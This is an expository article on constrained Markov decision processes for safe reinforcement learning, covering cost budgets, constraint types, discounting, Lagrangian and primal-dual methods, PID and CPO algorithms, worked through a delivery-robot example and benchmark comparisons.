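# Harm budgets in constrained Markov decision processes: when a cumulative safety limit cannot be met, and how policies are designed around it

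## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and what does its cost limit promise?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world, earning as much reward as it can while keeping a second running total, usually of harm or resource use, under a fixed limit. The model comes from operations research, where a typical problem is to send as much traffic as possible through a network while keeping delays and losses tolerable. Eitan Altman's 1999 book set out the theory and is still the usual reference. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, later adopted the model for safety problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the most common mathematical framework for safe reinforcement learning.

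A simpler way to limit the damage a robot does is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something breaks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still collide if it expects to gain more reward than that elsewhere, or if the designer got the scale of the penalty wrong. A CMDP measures reward and harm separately, so the designer can set a limit in units of harm without first deciding how much reward a unit of harm is worth. The solution method computes that exchange rate as the Lagrange multiplier.

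### The model

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state s describes the current situation, and an action a is something the agent can do there. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, either a single action (a deterministic policy) or a probability for each action (a randomised policy).

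A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a), a number that records the harm done at one step, and a budget d, the limit on accumulated cost. Over a run of T steps the problem is to choose the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,

where the sums run over the steps t = 1, …, T and E denotes the average over everything that chance might do while the agent follows the policy. A policy that meets the budget is feasible, and so is a problem for which such a policy exists. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own budget.

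Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, explain that a constrained Markov decision process is harder than an ordinary one because costs arise at individual steps but the constraint applies to the whole run. A step therefore can't be judged acceptable on its own. For example, whether a breakage on Tuesday is acceptable depends on what happens during the rest of the week.

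### A robot with ten deliveries

Suppose a robot has ten deliveries to make and can make each one quickly or carefully. A quick delivery earns a reward of 3 and breaks something with probability 0.2. A careful delivery earns a reward of 1 and breaks something with probability 0.05. Each breakage has a cost of 1, and the robot earns the reward whether or not something breaks. The state is the number of deliveries made so far.

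If the robot makes n fast deliveries, its expected reward is 3n + (10 − n) = 10 + 2n, and its expected cost is 0.2n + 0.05(10 − n) = 0.5 + 0.15n. Ten fast deliveries earn 30 and break two things on average, while ten careful ones earn 10 and break 0.5, the lowest expected cost of any policy. If the budget is d = 1.25, the constraint 0.5 + 0.15n ≤ 1.25 gives n ≤ 5, so the best the robot can do is make five fast deliveries and five careful ones, for an expected reward of 20. The order doesn't matter. Changing plans in response to breakages wouldn't help either, because the same two formulas hold when n is the average number of fast deliveries.

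With a penalty instead of a budget, the designer would have had to guess how large to make the penalty. At 10 per breakage, a fast delivery is worth 3 − 2 = 1 and a careful one 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot would make all ten deliveries fast and break two things on average.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Counting fast deliveries solves the robot's problem because its choices never affect what situation it meets next. In most problems, an action changes which states the agent will reach later, so the expected total cost becomes a complicated expression involving products of probabilities. The standard solution is to search over how often the agent visits each combination of state and action, instead of searching over policies.

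Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, give the construction for runs of fixed length. Let qₜ(s, a) be the probability that at step t the agent is in state s and takes action a. This collection of numbers is the occupancy measure of the policy. The numbers cannot be negative, and at the first step they must agree with the starting state. They must also balance from one step to the next, because the probability of being in a state now has to equal the probability that flowed into it from the step before:

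Σₐ qₜ(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) qₜ₋₁(s′, a′),  with the sum on the right over all s′ and a′.

Any set of numbers that passes these tests is the occupancy measure of some policy, and one recovers that policy by division: in state s at step t, the agent takes action a with probability qₜ(s, a) / Σᵦ qₜ(s, b), where b runs over the available actions. (If the agent never reaches s at that step, it does not matter what the policy does there.)

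The expected total reward is Σ qₜ(s, a) r(s, a) and the expected total cost is Σ qₜ(s, a) c(s, a), so both are weighted sums of the unknowns qₜ(s, a). The problem is therefore a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Efficient software for linear programs has existed for decades. For the robot, let xₜ be the probability that delivery t is fast. The program is then to maximise Σ (1 + 2xₜ) subject to Σ (0.05 + 0.15xₜ) ≤ 1.25, with every xₜ between 0 and 1. Every optimal solution has Σ xₜ = 5. For example, the robot can make five fast deliveries and five slow ones, or it can set every xₜ to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin before each delivery.

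An ordinary MDP doesn't need this machinery, because one can work out the best action at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on back to the start. Kalagarla and colleagues note that this backward method fails once there is a budget, and the robot example shows why. If a run starts with four deliveries and the full budget of 1.25, the robot should make all four fast, at an expected cost of 0.8. If a run starts with ten deliveries and the robot has followed a plan of making the first five fast, it should make the last four carefully. With four deliveries left, the state and everything that can happen from it are the same in both runs, but the right action differs because the longer run also spends part of its budget on earlier deliveries.

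### Why the best policy may toss a coin

An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may not. If the robot's budget is raised slightly, to 1.3, the constraint allows 5⅓ fast deliveries on average. A robot that decides in advance how to make each delivery can make five of them fast, for a reward of 20. If it also makes a sixth delivery fast with probability one third, it uses the whole budget on average and earns about 20.67. Randomizing helps more when the robot cannot count its deliveries and has to treat them all alike. A deterministic policy must then always go fast, which exceeds the budget, or always go carefully, which earns 10. Flipping a fair coin before each delivery to choose between the two earns 20 on average.

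*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on results from Altman's book, gives a two-state example in which the best policy also depends on where the agent starts. In the left-hand state the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the objective and subtracts 1 from a second total that must not fall below zero on average. In the right-hand state the agent can only stay, which adds 1 to both. Only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, always moving right is infeasible and always staying scores 0.25, while moving right a third of the time meets the constraint exactly and scores 0.5. The best probability of moving right changes with the probability of starting on the left, so no single policy is best for all starting probabilities, as one would be in an ordinary MDP.

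The reason lies in the geometry of the possible occupancy measures. They form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners belong to deterministic policies. A linear objective reaches its maximum at some corner. The budget cuts through the polytope and creates new corners part-way along the old edges, where two deterministic policies mix. The geometry also limits how much randomising is needed. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that if some policy satisfies all M constraints of a discounted problem, there is an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one budget, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions, as in the robot's sixth delivery. Alternatively, the agent can draw one deterministic policy at random at the outset and keep to it for the whole run. By the classical bound, such a mixture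 needs at most one more policy than there are constraints. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this bound for a class of long-run average problems by counting only the independent constraints that bind.

Engineers do not always want a system that chooses actions at random because, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges, such a system is hard to explain and hard to hold to account. But ruling out randomness can lower the achievable reward, and deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of cost limits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

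For any policy, even one that uses the full history, dividing its occupancy measure as above gives a policy that depends only on the current state and step number and has the same occupancy measure. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward and expected cost, so remembering the past gives no advantage under an expected budget. For example, the optimal policy may have a robot make its first five deliveries fast. If the robot breaks something on each of the first two, it has already exceeded its budget, but the policy still has it make the next three fast.

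### What a limit on the average leaves open

Under the five-and-five policy, the chance that nothing breaks is 0.8⁵ × 0.95⁵, or about 25%, and the chance of exactly one breakage is about 38%. The other 36% or so of runs have two or more breakages, which exceeds the budget of 1.25. The policy is still feasible because the constraint applies to the average over runs. The constraint also doesn't distinguish between policies with the same average number of breakages. If the robot instead tosses a single coin in the morning to decide whether to make all ten deliveries fast or all ten carefully, it still earns 20 and breaks 1.25 things on average, but its bad days are worse.

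| Policy | Expected reward | Expected breakages | Runs with 2 or more | Runs with 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fast | 30 | 2.0 | 62% | 12% |
| All careful | 10 | 0.5 | 9% | 0.1% |
| Five of each | 20 | 1.25 | 36% | 2.3% |
| One coin toss for the whole day | 20 | 1.25 | 36% | 6.1% |

Under this limit, a company that sends out a thousand such robots can expect roughly 1,250 breakages and insure itself accordingly. For a single run, the general guarantee is Markov's inequality: if costs are never negative, the probability that the total reaches k is at most d/k. With d = 1.25, the probability of ten or more breakages is at most one in eight. This guarantee is weak, but nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the environment, because a policy that breaks nothing in seven runs out of eight and ten things in the eighth averages exactly 1.25. A limit on the average suits an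 insurer with many small claims, but it is poorly suited to a household that owns one robot, and even more poorly suited to harm that happens only once.

### Limits on every run

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Limiting the expected total cost is among the most popular, which the survey attributes to convenience, since cost then has the same mathematical form as reward and the same methods work for both. Several of the alternatives are much stricter.

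An almost-sure constraint limits the total cost of every possible run, so the probability that Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d must equal 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies this version with a cost of 0 or 1 at each step, as in the delivery example. The budget of 1.25 left room for five fast deliveries when it limited the average cost. As an almost-sure limit, it allows at most one breakage per run, because breakages come in whole units. No policy can guarantee that if the robot must make all ten deliveries, since even ten careful ones produce two or more breakages in about 9% of runs.

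If the robot can refuse deliveries, earning nothing and risking nothing, the almost-sure budget becomes feasible. The best policy is to go fast until the first breakage and refuse every delivery after it, which earns about 13.4. Under the expected constraint, the optimum is 20 with or without refusals, so requiring the budget to hold almost surely lowers the best earnings by about 6.6. The new policy also depends on whether something has already broken, so the earlier result about memory no longer holds. *Saute RL* (2022), which also uses almost-sure budgets, describes them as much stronger than limits on the average or on tail risk.

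An anytime constraint is stricter still. It limits the running total at every step, so that with probability 1 the cost accumulated up to step t is at most d for every t. If costs are never negative, the total cannot fall, so a run that ends within the budget was within it throughout. The almost-sure and anytime constraints are therefore equivalent for the delivery robot, but they can differ when some costs are negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a car whose cost is the fuel it burns and whose budget is the capacity of its tank, with filling stations as negative costs. A car that runs out of fuel halfway cannot make up for it by refilling later. Similarly, if the robot could repair things, a day with two breakages followed by one repair would satisfy the almost-sure limit but violate the anytime limit at the second breakage.

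McMahan and Zhu prove that setting a smaller expected budget is not a reliable substitute for an anytime limit. Policies that are optimal for an expected limit can exceed an anytime limit by any amount, and a budget small enough to prevent this can lose almost all the reward or leave no feasible policy. For example, the lowest expected budget that any policy can meet for the robot that must make every delivery is 0.5, and even then one run in twelve has two or more breakages. Finding the best policy is also harder under an anytime constraint, where the problem is NP-hard.

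Two other kinds of constraint fall between a limit on the average cost and a limit on the cost of every run. A chance constraint limits the probability of going over budget. A 10% limit would allow the all-careful robot but not the one that makes five deliveries of each kind. A tail-risk constraint limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains as the expected loss in the worst α% of cases. For the five-and-five policy, the worst tenth of runs averages about 3.3 breakages. One can sometimes choose the cost function so that a limit on the expected total implies a chance constraint, but *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two are not equivalent.

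### What discounting does to a harm limit

Reinforcement learning agents often run for a long time or have no fixed end, and an endless sum of rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which multiplies the reward t steps from the start by γᵗ. Many CMDPs discount costs in the same way. The constraint then becomes E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d, so d limits the expected discounted sum of costs rather than the total amount of harm.

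If an agent incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step, forever, and γ = 0.99, its discounted total cost is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. The undiscounted total is 100 after a thousand steps and 1,000 after ten thousand, and it grows without limit. An agent that meets a discounted budget of 10 can therefore do any amount of damage, given enough time.

Such a budget resembles a limit on the rate of harm, and some researchers set it that way on purpose. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) takes a tolerable frequency of dangerous actions, one step in ten, and divides it by 1 − γ to get a discounted budget of d = 10. The conversion assumes that dangerous actions are spread evenly over time, but an agent pursuing reward has no reason to spread them evenly. At γ = 0.99, a breakage at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of one at the start, and a breakage at step 500 for less than 0.01. A robot that broke nothing for its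 first 500 deliveries and then something on every delivery after that, without end, would have a discounted total of about 0.66, well within a budget of 1.

Other researchers drop the discount and limit the long-run average cost per step, which *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) defines alongside the discounted version. This is explicitly a limit on a rate, and harm that continues at a constant rate counts in full no matter how late it starts. But it does not bound total harm either, because any finite amount of harm, however large, averages to zero over infinitely many steps.

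The discounted figure can be read as an actual expected count if the run has a probability 1 − γ of ending after each step. This has the same effect on the expected sum as multiplying by γ at each step, which is how *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) treats expected discounted cost as a special case of expected total cost. If a robot faces a 1% chance of retirement after every delivery, it makes a hundred deliveries on average, and at 0.1 breakages each the expected total is 10. If the robot instead stays in service until somebody decides to retire it, the 1% is the designer's assumption rather than a real chance of retirement, and the bound depends on that assumption.

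A budget meant to limit total harm therefore needs an undiscounted sum. Satija and colleagues use a fixed number of steps, and Castellano and colleagues assume that every run eventually ends. If a run never ends, any constant positive rate of harm eventually exceeds a finite budget, so the agent can stay within the budget only if its expected harm per step falls towards zero.

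## How do Lagrangian and primal-dual methods find a policy within the budget?

The linear program over occupancy measures requires known transition probabilities and has a separate unknown for every state, action and step. For a robot that sees through a camera, nobody can list the states, let alone their transition probabilities. Lagrangian methods avoid both problems by using a penalty to enforce the budget. They subtract λ units of reward for each unit of harm and give the combined reward to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They then raise λ if the resulting policy exceeds the harm budget and lower it if the policy stays under.

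### The Lagrangian and the price of harm

Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d),  with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrangian L subtracts λ from a policy's total reward for each unit of harm over the budget and adds λ for each unit left unused. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L means solving an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc.

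The dual function D(λ) is the maximum of the Lagrangian L(π, λ) over all policies π, for a given multiplier λ ≥ 0. It is never smaller than J\*, the best reward within the budget, because a feasible policy has J_C(π) ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. Every λ ≥ 0 therefore gives an upper bound on J\*, and the dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out that this problem is convex in every environment, because D is the maximum of functions that are linear in λ. The dual problem also has only one variable for each constraint.

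For the delivery robot with n fast deliveries and a budget of 1.25,

L = 10 + 2n − λ(0.5 + 0.15n − 1.25) = 10 + 0.75λ + n(2 − 0.15λ).

Making one more delivery fast rather than carefully adds 2 to the reward and 0.15λ to the penalty for breakages. If λ is below 2/0.15, about 13.3, the best response is to make all ten deliveries fast, and D(λ) = 30 − 0.75λ. If λ is above that value, the best response is to make all ten carefully, and D(λ) = 10 + 0.75λ. The two lines cross at λ = 2/0.15, where D is 20, the same as the optimal reward from the linear program.

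The optimal multiplier λ\* measures how fast the best reward grows as the budget loosens. Raising the budget from 1.25 to 1.3 raised the robot's best reward from 20 to about 20.67, an increase of 0.05 × 13.3, where 13.3 is λ\*. A designer can check the budget by comparing λ\* with the harm a breakage does, measured in units of reward. A budget of 1.25 is too strict if that harm is worth only 5 and too loose if it is worth 50. Once the budget reaches 2, the robot can make every delivery fast and λ\* falls to zero.

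### Why the duality gap is zero

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and J\*. It is zero for the robot, but it can be positive when a problem is not convex, and reinforcement learning problems are generally not convex in the parameters that define the policy. *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a non-convex CMDP with softmax policies, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of a parameter. In the example, the expected reward is not concave in the parameters, and the parameters that meet the constraint do not form a convex set, so two settings can each meet the constraint while a setting between them violates it.

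Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is still zero. They average occupancy measures instead of parameters. Let P(d) be the best reward available with budget d. If we average the occupancy measures of the optimal policies for two different budgets, the result is the occupancy measure of some policy. Reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so this policy earns the average of the two rewards and incurs the average of the two costs. The best reward at the average budget is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards. The same holds for any other weights, so P is concave.

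A concave curve lies on or below its tangent. If λ\* is the slope of the tangent at d, any policy with cost J_C(π) earns at most J\* + λ\*(J_C(π) − d). Moving the last term to the other side gives L(π, λ\*) ≤ J\* for every policy, so D(λ\*) ≤ J\*. Since D is never smaller than J\*, D(λ\*) = J\*.

The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that the problem is strictly feasible, meaning that some policy meets the budget with a positive margin ζ. Without that margin, d may lie at the very edge of the feasible budgets, where the curve can be vertical and have no finite slope. Strict feasibility also limits the price. If a policy π̄ has margin ζ, its Lagrangian at λ\* is at least J(π̄) + λ\*ζ and at most J\*, so

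λ\* ≤ (J\* − J(π̄)) / ζ.

The all-careful robot has a margin of 0.75 and a reward of 10, so the bound is (20 − 10)/0.75, which equals the critical price. Many algorithms use a bound of this kind to cap λ. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still assume strict feasibility for this purpose in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*. When no policy meets the budget, there is no such bound, and λ can grow without limit.

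The proof also requires that all randomised policies be available. Suppose the robot had only two policies, always fast and always careful. The best feasible reward would be 10, but the dual function would be unchanged, with a minimum of 20, so the gap would be 10.

Using a neural network also restricts the choice of policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can imitate any policy to within an error ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so at γ = 0.99 the error is multiplied by 100. They acknowledge that most networks in common use are less flexible than this, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A single normal distribution cannot represent a policy that chooses at random between two very different actions.

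Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two limits and the policy must do well in the worst case. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the two limits are equal.

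### Why a fixed penalty is not equivalent to a constraint

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the zero duality gap that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from the search for the right multipliers. Even so, a designer who knew λ\* could not necessarily replace the constraint with a fixed penalty in the reward.

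The robot example shows why this fails. At the critical penalty, ten fast deliveries score 30 − 26.7, ten careful ones score 10 − 6.7, and five of each score 20 − 16.7, which all come to 3.3. A learning algorithm that maximises the penalised reward may return any of these policies, including the one that breaks two things on average. At any other penalty, it returns all fast or all careful deliveries. No fixed penalty singles out the policies that break 1.25 things on average. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, warn against treating the problem as an ordinary MDP even at the optimal multiplier, a mistake known as the "scalarization fallacy". Zero duality gap means the two problems have the same optimal value, but they can still have different optimal policies.

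The right penalty also changes with the task. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 15, so that the robot makes every delivery carefully, and the company later raises the reward for a fast delivery from 3 to 4. The critical penalty becomes 3/0.15 = 20. A penalty of 15 is now too low, so the robot makes every delivery fast and expected breakages rise from 0.5 to 2. A robot with a budget of 1.25 expected breakages instead of a fixed penalty would still make five deliveries of each kind.

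Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, found the same sensitivity in simulation. They trained a four-legged robot, called an ant, to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region, and tried penalty coefficients of 1, 5 and 50. The ant maximised its reward but incurred very high costs with a coefficient of 1, and kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that a designer cannot calculate, before running the algorithm, which penalty will produce a desired level of safety.

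### The primal-dual loop

A primal-dual method searches for the price and the policy together. In its simplest form it repeats four steps, usually starting from λ = 0:

1. Train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy several times and average the costs, which gives an estimate of J_C.
3. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.
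4. Return to step 1 with the new price.

The penalty λ on harm rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy stays below it. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for causing harm. The third step is gradient descent on the dual function, because the slope of D at λ is d − J_C for the policy that is optimal at that λ. Since D is convex, descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

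Paternain and colleagues prove that the loop brings D(λ) close to J\*. How close depends on the step size, the flexibility of the network and how well the learner does in the first step. They tested the loop on a grid where the shortest route to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge, and required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. The duality gap practically vanished when they solved the first step exactly, and shrank more slowly when they replaced that step with a single small improvement to the policy. In both cases the agent learned to take the safe bridge.

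Most practical systems update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together, because training the policy to convergence before every change to the multiplier takes too long. The classical convergence proofs for this approach require the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy.

### Why the policy swings

In the delivery example, the loop finds the multiplier λ but not the policy. Suppose η = 2 and the learner always finds the best response exactly. At λ = 0 the robot makes every delivery fast, which exceeds the budget by 0.75, so λ rises by 1.5. After nine such increases, λ reaches 13.5 and the robot switches to making every delivery carefully. That is 0.75 below the budget, so λ falls back to 12 and the robot makes every delivery fast again. From then on, λ alternates between 12 and 13.5, and the expected cost between 2 and 0.5.

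The dual function stays near its minimum throughout, at 21 or 20.1, as Paternain and colleagues' theorem guarantees. But no policy the loop produces makes five deliveries of each kind. A smaller step size reduces the swings in the multiplier but not in the policy, because the best response jumps from one extreme to the other whenever the multiplier crosses 13.3, however slightly.

The cost meets the budget only on average over many rounds. If the Lagrange multiplier stays above zero after the start, the average cost over K rounds exceeds the budget by exactly the current multiplier divided by ηK. After 100 rounds the multiplier is 12, so the average cost is 12/200 = 0.06 over budget, at 1.31. With more rounds, the average cost approaches the budget of 1.25 and the average reward approaches 20.

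The company can get this average in deployment by storing all the policies and having the robot draw one at random each morning. In the long run this is equivalent to the single coin toss for the whole day, which makes the bad days worse. Most engineers would rather deploy the last policy that training produced, but for this robot that policy is always one of the extremes.

### Guarantees for the average

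Ding and colleagues' 2020 method changes the policy gradually, so the delivery robot shifts from fast to careful over many rounds instead of switching abruptly. Each round takes a natural policy gradient step, which accounts for how much the action probabilities change. The step multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its advantage, the amount by which that action beats the policy's average at the current value of the multiplier λ. For the robot, this multiplies the odds of a fast delivery by e raised to the power of the step size times (2 − 0.15λ). The method updates λ as before, but with a cap.

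"Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes" proves that after T rounds, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation are each at most a constant divided by √T, even though the problem is not convex. The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, but its constant can be large. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor γ, the bound on the average shortfall is 4/((1 − γ)²√T). At γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100, and it takes 1.6 billion rounds to bring the bound down to 1. This is a worst-case bound, and the method may do much better in practice.

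Because the guarantee applies to averages, rounds below the budget can offset rounds above it. Zhou and colleagues prove similar bounds for agents that must also learn a compact description of their environment, and state that these bounds "do not imply per-episode safety during learning".

### Why gradual updates still oscillate

One might expect the swing to die out once the policy moves gradually, but small steps do not guarantee this. Let the number of fast deliveries n change at the rate 2 − 0.15λ, which is the slope of the Lagrangian in n, and let λ change at the rate α(0.15n − 0.75), which is α times the excess over the budget. Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

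n″ = −0.0225α(n − 5),

where n″ is the acceleration of n. This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. As long as n stays between 0 and 10, it swings back and forth around 5 forever. When n passes 5 on the way up, the price is still too low, because it has only begun to accumulate the excess, and by the time n has come back down to 5, the price is too high.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) starts from the general form of this equation, which Platt and Barr derived in 1988. The general form contains a friction term that depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. The robot's reward and cost are straight lines in n, so the friction term is zero. In experiments with neural networks, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most of the environments they tried.

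### Methods whose last policy converges

Ding and colleagues' 2023 paper supplies the missing curvature by regularisation. It adds τ(H(π) + λ²/2) to the Lagrangian, where H(π) is an entropy term that measures how random the policy is and τ is a small positive number. The policy maximises the new expression and the price minimises it, so the first term favours randomness and the second holds the price down. The robot's best response is now to make each delivery fast with probability

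1 / (1 + e^(−(2 − 0.15λ)/τ)),

which falls smoothly as the price rises. The new problem has exactly one solution, and the paper proves that policy and price both converge to it.

That solution is slightly wrong for the original problem because the multiplier λ settles where J_C − d = τλ, which leaves the policy a little above the budget. With τ = 0.01, the robot makes each delivery fast with probability 0.59 and breaks 1.38 things on average, against a budget of 1.25. A smaller τ reduces the error but also weakens the damping. The designer can instead give the algorithm a slightly smaller budget than the real one. Ding and colleagues note that if the budget is reduced enough, the last policy need not violate the real constraint.

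Their second method keeps the Lagrangian unchanged but updates each variable with an "optimistic" gradient, which predicts the other variable's next change. It converges at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, but the factor depends on the problem. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the last policy converges for a regularised method with any number of constraints. The proof assumes that the algorithm can compute expected rewards and costs exactly, whereas a robot that learns from trial runs has only noisy estimates of them.

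### Controlling the price like a thermostat

Stooke and colleagues change only the rule for the price. In control engineering, the ordinary update is integral control: the price is the running sum of past violations. A controller that reacts only to a running sum is slow to respond, and engineers usually add a proportional term, which reacts to the present error, and a derivative term, which reacts to its rate of change. The combination is known as PID control. The new rule is

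λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,prev)),

where I is the running sum of violations, never allowed below zero, J_C,prev is the cost at the previous round, and the three constants K set the strength of each term. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is essentially the ordinary update.

In the spring equation, a proportional term of strength β adds −0.0225βn′, where n′ is the rate at which n changes. This term acts as friction, so the number of fast deliveries settles at 5. The derivative term raises the Lagrange multiplier while cost is still climbing towards the limit. It is zero when cost is falling, so it never slows a return to safety. The integral term is still needed because the proportional term is zero when the policy is exactly on budget and could not hold the multiplier at 13.3 by itself.

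Stooke and colleagues tested the rule on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around an arena and incur a cost when they touch hazards. They limited the undiscounted cost of each 1,000-step episode. In one task with a four-legged robot, the ordinary update made costs oscillate at all four limits they tried, from 50 to 200. Proportional control damped the oscillation while keeping rewards high. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillation, but the Lagrange multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Across four tasks, adding the proportional term reduced the total violation over training for a wide range of K_I.

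PID control lacks the convergence proofs of the regularised methods, and its three constants need tuning. Their suitable values also depend on the units of reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, the correct Lagrange multiplier is ten times larger too, and the old constants adjust it too weakly. Stooke and colleagues largely removed this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient.

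### Recomputing the price at every update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not carry a price from one round to the next. It tries to make every policy in training satisfy the budget. At each update it collects runs from the current policy and uses them to predict the reward and cost of nearby policies. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is at most d and which lies within a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy where the predictions should be accurate. Solving this small problem yields a fresh multiplier each time. Finally, the algorithm shortens the step until the estimates from the sampled runs satisfy both limits. (If no policy in the neighbourhood meets the budget, the algorithm takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.)

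Such a method would start with all careful deliveries and gradually raise the robot's chance of a fast delivery until the predicted cost reached 1.25. It would not swing back and forth, because the budget directly limits each step.

The predictions are only approximate when actions affect which states the agent visits. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

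where δ is the size of the trust region and ε_C is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400 ε_C. If costs are at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound is informative only if ε_C is below about 0.07. The algorithm's practical case therefore rests on experiments.

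In those experiments, Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust-region steps. The simulated agents (a point mass, the ant and a simple humanoid) had to run in a circle or gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it there. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. In the ant's circle task, its cost spiked when the ant first learned to run, around the 350th update, because the Lagrange multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

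CPO remains a common starting point for new algorithms, among them *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

### How the methods compare on benchmarks

CPO did less well in Safety Gym, a set of 18 benchmark environments designed by Ray and colleagues. They randomised each environment's layout at the start of every episode so that an agent could not succeed by memorising a route. They compared CPO with two standard algorithms, TRPO and PPO, each with and without a Lagrangian penalty, and measured the final policy's reward, whether it satisfied the constraint, and the average cost over the whole of training. To their surprise, CPO did poorly compared with the Lagrangian versions. Achiam was a lead author of both the CPO paper and the benchmark, so rivalry does not explain the finding.

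A plausible explanation is that CPO recomputes its multiplier at each policy update, so the multiplier doesn't build up to correct cost predictions that are persistently too low. An ordinary multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the limit.

*Saute RL*, which proposes a competing method, later compared these approaches on several tasks, using the data from training as Stooke and colleagues had done. On a task called Car Goal, *Saute RL* reports these figures:

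| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |

The PID version had the lowest mean cost of the four, about 18% below the ordinary Lagrangian version, but also the highest 99th percentile. All three constrained methods had a 90th percentile within four units of the unconstrained method's, so on this task limiting the average cost barely affected the high-cost runs.

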